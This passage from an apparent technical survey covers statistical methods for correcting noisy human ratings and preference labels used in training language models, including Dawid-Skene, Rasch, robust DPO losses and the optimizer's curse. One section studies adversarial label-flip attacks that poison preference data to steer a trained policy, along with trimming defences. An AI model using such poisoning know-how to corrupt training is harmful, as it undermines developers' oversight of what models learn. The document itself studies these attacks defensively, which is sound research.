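Suppose three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 compare answers A and B, and vote A, B, B. With even prior odds, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is the better answer is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 80%, although the majority chose B. In the next round of counting, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this pair, and the other two get 0.2 each.

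The same rule works as a weighted vote. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show that for two equally common labels, the best weight for a rater is the log-odds that the rater is right. The weight is 2.2 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.4 for an accuracy of 0.6, so six of the weaker raters must agree to outvote the strong one. In the example, weighted voting is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 79% of the time, less often than the strong rater alone.

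It may seem odd that a procedure that starts from the majority can find out that the majority is less accurate. The evidence is in how often each pair of raters agrees. The strong rater agrees with each weak one on 58% of pairs, but the weak ones agree with each other on only 52%. Let a rater's skill be $\theta = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, so that guessing has a skill of zero. If errors are independent, twice the agreement rate of two raters minus one equals the product of their skills, here 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Bonald and Combes then solve for one rater at a time:

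$$\theta_1^2 = \frac{(\theta_1\theta_2)(\theta_1\theta_3)}{\theta_2\theta_3} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

This gives a skill of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9, with no answer key.

Estimates of each reader's error rates can change how one interprets a rating. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three experienced readers had checked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. They estimated that the first and third readers each missed about a quarter of true cases and wrongly flagged about 1% of healthy men, while the second missed 36% and wrongly flagged 3.5%. If only one reader flags a man, a majority vote treats him as healthy. With these error rates, though, his chance of disease is 27% if the first reader flagged him and only 6% if the second did.

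A confusion matrix can also correct for a rater's unusual use of a label. Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues, in *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, had four geologists sort 269 possible volcanoes into five types, from unmistakable to absent. When one geologist wrote "type 3", the model gave a 67% probability to type 2 and only 18% to type 3.

The improvement over voting is often modest. In a 2021 tutorial for EACL, a computational-linguistics conference, the presenters applied the method to judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. It matched the official answer about 93% of the time, compared with about 90% for majority voting, which still means it removed about three in ten of voting's errors.

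Small datasets are a problem because the model has so many parameters. Five raters using a four-point scale have 60 error rates in total, and Dawid and Skene had only 45 patients. Walter and Irwig expect such estimates to be very unstable. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that the procedure often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as if a rater who had made no mistakes so far could never make one. Their software starts from a weak prior that raters are right 60% of the time, equivalent to about eight ratings for each row of the matrix. It can also pull each rater's matrix towards the group's average, which helps most with raters who have rated few items.

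### Harsh raters and cautious raters

On a seven-point scale, a full confusion matrix would need 42 error rates for each rater. Psychometricians who study exam marking use a simpler description, which assumes that quality lies along a single line and that raters divide that line differently. Besides severity, they look for centrality, the habit of using only the middle of the scale, and extremity, the habit of using mostly the ends. Other rater effects include the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects the scores on every criterion.

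The many-facet Rasch model estimates these habits together with the quality of the work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a version that gives the log-odds of a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = q_i - d_m - s_r - \tau_{rk}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of output $i$, $d_m$ is the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $m$, and $s_r$ is the rater's severity. The threshold $\tau_{rk}$ marks where rater $r$ passes from a score of $k-1$ to $k$. Suppose a rater of average severity is equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6. For a rater one unit more severe, the odds of a 6 rather than a 5 fall to 0.37 to 1, so a 5 is nearly three times as likely. A 5 from the severe rater therefore leads to a higher estimate of quality than a 5 from the average one. If a rater's thresholds are far apart, the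 middle scores cover a wide range of quality, so the spread of the thresholds measures centrality.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to scores that OpenAI had released from its work on training summarisers with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers, models trained on human-written examples, and models trained with RLHF. At least two raters scored each of 371 summaries. Agreement ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between scores more than small ones. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

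The correction changed the ranking. By raw average, T5 ranked first among the models, a model trained on human-written news summaries came second, and the larger RLHF model came third. After the correction, two RLHF models ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the raters who scored the larger RLHF model were severe and kept to the middle of the scale. A developer who relied on the raw averages might have chosen the wrong training method.

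The new ranking is less secure than it looks. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's ratings by a similar amount, with little effect on the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each source's ratings separately, because they could not estimate a model that included the source as a factor. Adding one unit to every quality and every severity leaves the formula unchanged, so each of the 19 fits needs its own zero point, and the new ranking depends on where those zero points are set. No outside measure of quality shows which ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their study a proof of concept, and it shows that rater effects are large enough to be worth checking.

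### Rater quality in comparisons

Severity cancels out when people compare two candidates, but carelessness does not. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add one number for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into scores. With probability $a_r$ the rater judges the pair properly, and otherwise tosses a coin. If $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, the chance that rater $r$ picks A is

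$$a_r\,p + \frac{1 - a_r}{2}$$

This amounts to a separate flip rate of $(1-a_r)/2$ for each rater. The fitting procedure alternates as in Dawid-Skene and weights each recorded choice by the probability that the rater was paying attention, which is $a_r p/(a_r p + (1-a_r)/2)$, where $p$ is now the probability of the outcome that the rater reported. For a rater with $a_r = 0.8$, a choice with a predicted probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.88, and the opposite choice gets 0.44. Unexpected choices still count, but they count less, and a rater who reports many of them loses influence.

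Aczel and colleagues compared their model with plain Bayesian Bradley-Terry on several datasets by drawing repeated random samples of the comparisons and recording how often a sample produced the same winner as the full dataset. For a mixed group of raters judging compressed images, their model raised this share from 75% to 99%. It raised the share from 24% to 62% for raters who had not passed a quality screen, and from 98.9% to 99.8% for those who had. The full ranking became hardly more stable in any of these groups. On another dataset, rated by only five people who were probably very careful, the plain model gave the more stable ranking.

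These figures measure how consistent a method is with itself, and a method could be consistently wrong. One result does allow an outside check, because the image set included the uncompressed originals, which ought to rank first. With unscreened raters, the new model ranked the originals first, but plain Bradley-Terry and an older model that accounts for rater quality did not.

### Rater quality in preference training

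Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the idea to training language models. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), changes the data and the weights in DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. RGPO first fits a Dawid-Skene model with three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Each rater's accuracy score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix. RGPO uses the most probable true label for each pair as the training label and drops pairs labelled as ties.

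It then measures how far the accurate raters agree. Leaving out votes for a tie, let $P$ be the share of the vote for A, with each vote weighted by the rater's accuracy score. The agreement on the pair is

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The pair's term in the DPO loss is multiplied by $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1)$, where λ sets how sharply the weights differ. At the default of λ = 1, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous pair, 0.59 for a vote of three to one among equally accurate raters, and 0.50 for an even split. Contested pairs therefore keep more than half the influence of unanimous ones.

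Huang and colleagues trained two open models with seven to eight billion parameters on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 that they used has 11,824 comparisons. The table gives win rates against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, corrected for the benchmark's bias towards long answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference.

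| Model and dataset | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO | SimPO | SimPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MultiPref | 30% | 36% | 38% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5, MultiPref | 49% | 51% | 52% | 73% | 80% |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 30% | 29% | 32% | 29% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5, HelpSteer2 | 49% | 44% | 46% | 31% | 38% |

RGPO helped in every row of the table, though training on HelpSteer2 still made Qwen worse, only by less. On a second benchmark of harder questions, adding RGPO to DPO raised Llama's win rate on MultiPref from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered Qwen's from 78.2% to 77.1%. λ matters about as much as the method itself. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the win rate in the table varied between 36% and 39% as λ went from 0.5 to 3.

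Most of the benefit came from the Dawid-Skene step. In that same case, the new labels alone raised the win rate by 1.9 points, the weights alone by 0.2, and both together by 2.8. But the new labels also changed which pairs the model trained on. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, so RGPO dropped many more close pairs than a simple vote did. Huang and colleagues also tested a simpler filter, which removed judgements that raters had marked as unsure. It helped less, but it removed only 4% of the judgements, so the test doesn't rule out that the benefit comes from dropping close pairs.

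HelpSteer2 gives a further reason to suspect this. It doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the judgements stored first as one rater's, all those stored second as another's, and so on. They found systematic differences between the six positions, and RGPO improved the results. But each position may combine the judgements of many people, so the improvement is very unlikely to come from knowing which raters are careful.

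### How much the raters must overlap

None of these models can estimate the errors of a rater whose items nobody else has rated. For yes-or-no labels, Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data. With $R$ raters there are $2R+1$ unknowns (two error rates for each rater and the share of items that are truly positive) and $2^R-1$ frequencies. Two raters give three frequencies for five unknowns, which is too few. Three raters give seven for seven, which is just enough to fit the model but not to test its assumptions. Four raters give fifteen for nine, which leaves six for testing them.

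Large projects seldom have everyone rate everything. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (2017) treats raters as points in a network and joins two of them if they have rated some of the same items. It proves that when each rater has a single accuracy, those accuracies can be recovered, even from unlimited data, only if the network is connected and contains a loop with an odd number of raters, such as a triangle. For example, suppose four raters form a ring in which Ann shares items with Ben, Ben with Cat, Cat with Dan, and Dan with Ann. If Ann and Cat are right 90% of the time and Ben and Dan 70%, every neighbouring pair agrees on 66% of items. If the accuracies are swapped, every neighbouring pair still agrees on 66%, so the data can't distinguish the two cases.

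Rasch models similarly need raters to score some of the same outputs. If two groups of raters never score the same output, a harsh group with good outputs looks the same as a lenient group with poor ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough overlap to link all the raters. This conflicts with the advice for purely random error, which is to rate more candidates once each. Huang and colleagues found very few public preference datasets with several judgements per pair.

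Even a well-connected design may need a lot of data. In the three-rater example, the product of the two weak raters' skills is 0.04. With 400 shared items, the standard error of its estimate is 0.05, which is too large to distinguish the product from zero, and estimating the strong rater's accuracy requires dividing by this product. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of items needed grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the skill of the raters available for comparison. If those raters are half as far above chance, the project needs about 16 times as many items.

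### When careful raters are in the minority

The model works best when most raters are merely careless. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a crowd made up mostly of spammers. Majority voting fails there however many raters take part, while the error of the Dawid-Skene estimate falls exponentially as raters are added. Random answers don't agree with one another, so the few careful raters stand out. The paper also finds that majority voting is more robust when the model's assumptions are wrong.

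Dawid-Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose three of five raters always choose the longer answer, which is better on 60% of pairs, while the other two judge carefully and are right 90% of the time. Because the three agree on every pair, Bonald and Combes's formula gives them an accuracy of 100%. It gives the careful raters 58%, the rate at which each of them agrees with the other three. A majority vote would also choose the longer answer, but the model would treat that choice as certainly correct.

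Walter and Irwig saw this danger in their X-ray data. The second reader may have been less accurate, or the other two may have made the same mistakes, and with only three readers the data fit both explanations. Items that differ in difficulty cause a milder form of the problem, because everyone tends to err on the hard ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) therefore extends the Dawid-Skene model to items of unequal difficulty. This helps with hard items but would not remove a shared preference for long answers. Detecting that preference requires some items with known answers, like the uncompressed images in Aczel and colleagues' test.

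### The assumption of one true answer

Agreement alone also can't show which side is right. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (2019) shows that a suitable network of shared items reveals how skilled each rater is and which of two camps they belong to, but not which camp tends to be correct. Bonald and Combes choose between the camps by assuming that skill is positive on average.

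That assumption is safe for X-rays but less safe when people are saying which answer they like. Suppose most raters prefer short answers and one prefers detailed ones, so that this rater agrees with the inferred truth on only 10% of pairs. The log-odds weight is then −2.2, and this rater's vote for the detailed answer counts as much in favour of the short one as a vote for the short one from a rater with 90% accuracy. Aczel and colleagues' model would not reverse this rater's votes, because $a_r$ cannot fall below zero, but it would still give them no weight. Walter and Irwig had already warned that observers who often disagree with the majority may be using different criteria.

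Whether the assumption is reasonable therefore depends on the question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes cases where raters supply evidence about some fact from those where they play another role. It cites a DeepMind project that asked people whether an answer broke a specific rule, such as a ban on giving financial advice. Such a question has something close to a right answer, so a rater who often gets it wrong deserves less weight.

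Huang and colleagues write that their hidden "true preference" is a statistical summary and is not meant to force a single correct answer. In practice, RGPO must either choose a winner or drop the pair. When four raters split evenly over two lists of ways to keep food warm, RGPO chose the first list. The model calculated this result from the raters' estimated error rates and from how often each label occurs in the rest of the data, but the two raters who preferred the second list may not have made any mistake.

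## The view that the training method should withstand wrong labels

Few preference datasets contain the repeated judgements required to model individual raters. Some researchers therefore keep the labels as they are and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that wrong labels do less harm. A developer can use such a loss without knowing who made the mistakes, but has to assume something about how often labels are wrong or which pairs are mislabelled.

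### A loss that cancels random flips

Suppose that every recorded comparison names the wrong winner with the same probability ε. Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with recorded winner $w$ and recorded loser $l$, and $L(l,w)$ for the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a mixture $aL(w,l) + bL(l,w)$ that equals the clean loss on average. If A is the true winner, the label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the expected value of the mixture is

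$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]\,L(A,B) + \big[(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a\big]\,L(B,A)$$

This equals $L(A,B)$ if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the corrected loss:

$$\hat L(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.2 the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. If 80 of 100 copies of a pair have the right label and 20 have the wrong one, the total weight on $L(A,B)$ is 80 × 1.33 − 20 × 0.33 = 100, and the total weight on $L(B,A)$ is 20 × 1.33 − 80 × 0.33 = 0. Both totals are the same as with 100 correct labels.

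An older remedy, label smoothing, has a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus, and no denominator:

$$\bar L(w,l) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

Because of the change of sign, smoothing penalises confidence in the recorded winner, while the correction rewards it. Let $z$ be the gap in implied reward by which the policy favours the recorded winner, and let $p = \sigma(z)$ be the probability it gives to the recorded result. Since $L(l,w) = L(w,l) + z$, smoothing adds $\varepsilon z$ to the plain loss and the correction subtracts $\varepsilon z/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the policy towards the recorded winner when ε is 0.2.

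| Loss | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label-smoothed | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Corrected | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

When $p$ is 5%, the policy strongly favours the other answer, so the label may well be wrong. Smoothing weakens the push from such a pair. The correction strengthens it, but also strengthens the push from correct labels. Suppose the policy gives a 95% probability that A is better. Then 80 correct labels push it towards A with a force of 0.38 each, and 20 flipped ones push it towards B with 1.28 each. The net push is 5 towards A, the same as from 100 clean labels at 0.05 each.

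Smoothing lowers variance but introduces bias. If A is always truly better and a fifth of the labels are flipped, plain DPO converges to a probability of 80% for A. Smoothing converges to 68%, because it moves the target further towards 50% than the flips already have. Only the corrected loss has the true probability as its target, but it also has the highest variance. Random flips give the loss on one pair a variance of $0.06z^2$ with smoothing, $0.16z^2$ with plain DPO and $0.44z^2$ with the correction. At ε = 0.4, the variance of the corrected loss rises to $6z^2$.

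The correction therefore undoes the shrinkage that random flips cause, but it does not recover the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it still needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as plain DPO needs with clean data. Their proof assumes that the policy's scores are bounded. Without a bound, a network large enough to memorise single labels could lower the loss forever by widening the score gap in favour of each recorded winner, whether or not the label is right. This is possible because the push towards the recorded winner never falls below a fixed level, which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2.

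In their main experiment, the language model gpt2-large continued film reviews from the first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true objective. They flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random, which is exactly the kind of error the correction assumes. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the correction, which matched training on clean labels. With a separate reward model, the scores were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94 in the same order, so smoothing helped in that case.

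Chowdhury and colleagues next used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, whose flip rate is unknown. They tried four values of ε for the corrected loss, and 0.1 worked best. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers improved on the starting model's by 51% with the correction, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with smoothing. But the gain over plain DPO is modest, and smoothing was tested only with the ε that worked best for the corrected loss.

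### Flip rates that differ between pairs

It is unrealistic to assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped, because annotators err most often when two answers are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for many of these errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested labels drawn from that model and still found the scaling trend it was studying, although the labels differed from the noiseless ones in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. The plain loss is less robust to errors on clear-cut pairs. These errors may also depend on content, for instance if annotators skim long answers.

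Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair $i$ its own flip rate $\varepsilon_i$. They assume that the annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that a distraction or some other accident may then reverse the record. Their method, FA-DPO, minimises

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p)\big]$$

A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_i$ from six features: the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the policy, and of their implied rewards. Long or improbable text is harder to read, and a small difference in reward suggests that the choice was close. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so Xu and colleagues fit this regression using the policy from early in training, then update the two in turn. In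 a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

The push towards the recorded winner is now

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p + \varepsilon_i}\,(1-p)$$

For a pair with $p$ = 5% and $\varepsilon_i$ = 0.2, the push is 0.12, compared with 0.95 in plain DPO, so labels that the policy confidently contradicts have little effect in FA-DPO. The push is zero at $\varepsilon_i$ = 0.5. Above 0.5 it is negative, for example −0.30 at $\varepsilon_i$ = 0.8 and $p$ = 50%, and training moves the policy towards the recorded loser.

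Xu and colleagues tested the method on three open models: Pythia (one billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (eight billion) and Mistral (seven billion). The table gives win rates against each starting model, as judged by language models. UltraFeedback is a dataset rated by an AI system, and HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the two answers in each pair differ widely in quality.

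| Model and dataset | Added flips | DPO | Smoothed | Corrected | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, UltraFeedback | none | 67% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Pythia, UltraFeedback | 40% | 64% | 67% | 58% | 70% |
| Pythia, HH_Golden | none | 87% | 88% | 77% | 89% |
| Pythia, HH_Golden | 40% | 27% | 49% | 54% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 40% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 69% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 40% | 35% | 35% | 37% | 59% |

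With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO did best in every case, often by a wide margin. On the original datasets, it had almost no advantage in win rate, although it raised Pythia's accuracy at predicting UltraFeedback's preferences from 68% to 73%. The added flips also suited the method, because Xu and colleagues chose them with a logistic rule on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, flipping every pair for which the rule gave a probability of at least 0.8. They restricted FA-DPO to the length features to make the test harder, but errors that follow such a simple rule are still much easier to learn than a real annotator's mistakes.

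The theory has a similar gap. One theorem shows that the loss leads to the right policy if the flip rates are right. Another shows that the estimated flip rates converge to the right values if the policy's preferences are right. Neither shows that the policy and the estimated flip rates will correct each other when both start out wrong.

### Training for the worst case

Another approach avoids estimating flip rates. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the policy with the lowest loss on the worst dataset within some distance ρ of the real one:

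$$\min_\pi \;\max_{D:\,d(D,D_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(w,l)\big]$$

where $D_0$ is the distribution that produced the training data. The choice of distance $d$ determines what the policy is protected against. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses total variation, the share of probability that one must move to turn one distribution into the other, and aims at changes in the prompts that users send. With ρ = 0.1, the worst case takes a tenth of the weight from the pairs with the lowest loss and puts it on those with the highest. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against shifts in people's preferences, and needs no record of which group each rater belongs to. Its two versions, WDPO and KLDPO, use the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence.

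A flipped label on an easy pair produces a high loss, so this kind of worst-case protection has the side effect of giving that pair more weight. One implementation of KLDPO multiplies each pair's loss by $e^{(\text{loss}-\text{average})/0.05}$, up to a limit of 10, so a pair with a loss only 0.1 above the average gets more than seven times the weight of an average one. DR-DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), instead gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. At its usual setting the weight is proportional to $p$, so a pair with $p$ at 5% gets a nineteenth of the weight of a pair with $p$ at 95%.

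*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers the worst case only for the probability that one answer beats the other. It treats the prompts and answers as given, on the grounds that more data reduces uncertainty about them but not about what people prefer. In the simplest case, one answer is recorded as the winner, and its true probability of winning is anywhere between $1-\delta$ and 1. The worst case then adds $\delta z$ to the loss for pairs where the policy agrees with the label. Label smoothing adds the same penalty, so it also guards against the worst case for such pairs.

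In a stricter version of the problem, an adversary chooses which labels to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study this version in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, using a simple kind of policy. A frozen network turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and training adjusts only one weight for each number. Reversing a label then always shifts that pair's gradient by the same amount, $s_i = \beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' lists. A developer can calculate this amount before training without knowing whether the label is right.

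Their defence removes the $K$ pairs with the highest $s_i$, where $K$ is the largest number of flips that the developer expects, and trains on the rest. It makes no attempt to find the flipped labels. With $N$ pairs in total, and δ now standing for the highest score that remains, the gradient differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

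where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. The first term limits the cost of discarding good data, and the second limits the effect of any flips that remain. If training stays within a bounded region, the final policy is also within a fixed distance of the clean one, however long training lasts.

The guarantee holds for every choice of $K$ flips, but on these formulas alone, plain DPO has the better worst case. With no defence, $K$ flips can shift the gradient by at most $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the first term. Trimming can help in practice because discarding good pairs usually does less damage than the first term allows.

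Yang and colleagues tested their defence on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts, with a policy of 384 weights. The table shows the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean labels and each of the others, so lower is better. The "highest-impact" flips are those with the largest $s_i$. The targeted flips steer the policy in the opposite direction from the clean policy. The penalty discourages movement away from the starting weights.

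| Method | No flips | 30% random | 30% highest-impact | 30% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimmed | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimmed with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
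| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Each method did well when the flips matched its assumptions. The corrected loss, with ε set to its true value of 0.3, was by far the best on random flips, but on targeted flips it ended nearly four times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO did. Trimming excelled when the adversary flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and was worse than no defence until Yang and colleagues added the penalty. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement, and it also helped without trimming. WDPO and KLDPO each stayed about the same distance from the clean policy in all four conditions, including the one with no flips, so these stable methods still miss the clean policy when the labels are correct.

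Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test. On three smaller datasets with 5% targeted flips, all the methods with the penalty ended at least twice as far from the clean policy as plain DPO (0.030 compared with 0.015 on the Reddit data). With 20% flips, they ended closer to the clean policy than plain DPO did. If a developer's data contain few flips, this defence could therefore do more harm than the flips would have done.

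### What single labels cannot reveal

All of these methods need a setting that somebody has to choose, such as ε, ρ or $K$, and the labels often can't determine it. If the labels favour A in 74% of a large group of very similar pairs, A might truly win 74% of the time with no flips, 80% of the time with a flip rate of 10%, or 90% of the time with a flip rate of 20%.

Only further assumptions can separate these cases. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates error rates from noisy labels alone, but assumes that errors depend on the true label and not on the item. Under this assumption, a comparison with an obvious winner is as likely to be mislabelled as a close one. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, state that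 error rates cannot be identified if they may differ from item to item, and therefore assume that similar items have similar error rates. FA-DPO similarly assumes that the flip rate depends on length and a few other features. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows two flip rates for each pair, one for each possible true winner, and notes that nobody can construct the ideal weights directly because they depend on the unknown clean preferences.

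Repeated ratings would make it possible to estimate the error rate, though avoiding them was the main attraction of changing the loss. According to a theorem in *InstanT* (2023), identifying an item's own error rates requires three informative labels per item, and three are enough. A single overall rate requires fewer. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, calculate it from the agreement between raters, assuming that all raters are equally accurate and err independently. For balanced comparisons, this is the same calculation that turned 73% agreement into a flip rate of 16%. A sample of pairs with two labels each would then be enough to set ε for the whole dataset, provided the sample is typical and the errors are independent.

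Guessing the flip rate is risky, especially guessing too high. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and a developer sets ε to 0.3 in the corrected loss. If A truly wins 70% of the time, it wins 66% of the recorded comparisons, and the loss trains the policy toward a probability of 90%. If A's true share is 75% or more, the loss has no minimum, and training keeps increasing A's lead. Guessing too low does less harm. With a true rate of 30% and ε set to 0.1, the same 70% preference shrinks to about 60%, and A stays ahead. *DrEM* (2026), a study of video recommendation, proves that a corrected loss with pair-specific rates removes more noise the closer the estimated rates are to the true ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found in simulations that assuming a positive flip rate can make methods less accurate.

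A developer can tune ε on held-out comparisons, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, but those also contain flipped labels. Random flips pull every model's measured accuracy towards 50% but, given enough comparisons, do not change the models' ranking. If the flips follow a pattern, the model that has learned the pattern may score highest.

Methods that discount suspicious pairs also discard hard but correct ones. When Yang and colleagues trimmed 30% of a dataset in which some labels had been randomly flipped, about 70% of the pairs they removed had correct labels. Even when all the labels were correct, removing that many pairs moved the policy by 0.018. Discounting by loss is more selective, but a high loss shows only that the policy's prediction differs from the label, and the policy may be wrong.

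If the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, a policy will probably learn early in training to favour length, and will then strongly favour the longer answer in many of the other 20%, despite their correct labels. DR-DPO would give those labels little weight. FA-DPO might go further, because the difference in length is one of the features it uses to predict flipped labels. If the shorter answer usually wins when the difference is large, its flip model could put the error rate for such pairs above 0.5, and training would then push the policy towards the longer, worse answer.

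## The view that optimisation seeks out rating errors

Some errors remain in a set of ratings after any correction. An optimiser keeps the candidates with the highest scores, and a candidate can score highly because it is good or because its raters happened to be generous. The top scorer among many candidates is usually both good and overrated. According to the third view, errors that average to zero over all the candidates can therefore still do harm, because they don't average to zero over the candidates the optimiser keeps.

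### The winner's luck

In decision analysis, a firm might estimate the value of several projects and pick the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the firm should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three errors averages 0.85, so on average the firm expects 0.85 and gets nothing. Real differences between the projects reduce the disappointment. When their true values are one unit apart, the firm picks the best project 73% of the time, and its average disappointment is 0.54. The paper first reported this figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

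The same calculation works for ratings. Suppose that quality varies between candidates with variance $\sigma_q^2$, that each score adds an independent error with variance $\sigma_e^2$, and that both are normally distributed around zero. A candidate with score $y$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid y] = \rho\,y, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where ρ is the reliability of the scores. The remaining $(1-\rho)\,y$ is expected error. Let $\kappa_n$ be the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's average score and average quality are

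$$\mathbb{E}[y_{\text{win}}] = \kappa_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[q_{\text{win}}] = \rho\,\kappa_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

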